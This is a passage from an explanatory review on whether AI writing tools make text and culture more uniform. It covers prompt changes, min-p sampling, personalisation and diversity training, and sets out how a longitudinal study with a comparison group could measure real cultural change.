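The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new prompts for a metaphor, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to think of the most likely answer and choose another. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The prompts clearly varied the wording and made the most common idea less dominant, but they may not have added many new ideas.

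Changing how a model picks its words has done less to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method its inventors promoted as a way to get more varied text. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the inventors' own data don't show that min-p increases variety, so its failure here is little evidence against other methods.

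Personalisation could reduce cultural bias, but Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs more than the name of the user's country. Sakai and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, since drafts that matched the writer's culture barely changed the average style. However, everyone with the same task and type of draft received an identical text and kept most of it, so the emails must have become much more alike within each country, even when the difference between the countries remained. An AI that writes in a typical Japanese style for every Japanese user would preserve the national average but reduce individual variety. Models that learn from each person's own writing would avoid this, if people allow them to use it.

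Developers could also train models to produce more varied output. Sourati and colleagues describe methods that train on several good answers to each request, or that give extra reward for good answers that are rare. They consider these methods promising but doubt that the added variety will necessarily reflect real differences between people. A simpler option is for users to think of their own ideas before turning to AI. The review cites evidence that AI harms creativity most when people use it early in the process.

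### How to measure real cultural change

To find out whether AI is changing a culture, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and collect work they did both with and without AI. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a change in the tool for a change in the person. They would also need a comparison group, because cultures were already changing before AI.

Suppose the gap between two countries in how often people apologise in emails falls from 40 to 30 percentage points among people with access to AI, and from 40 to 36 among similar people without it. AI would then account for about 6 points of the 10-point fall. This estimate holds only if the groups are otherwise alike, so the best place to test this would be a school system or large employer that introduced AI to randomly chosen groups at different times.

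The study would need to measure wording, ideas and values separately, since the wording of Kaggle's programmers became more alike with no sign that their ideas did. It would have to measure differences within each country as well as between countries, and correct for the length of texts. It would also have to account for the effect of news events. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments became more alike for a few weeks after major political events because everyone was discussing the same thing. The largest jump on one forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and a careless researcher could have attributed it to ChatGPT.
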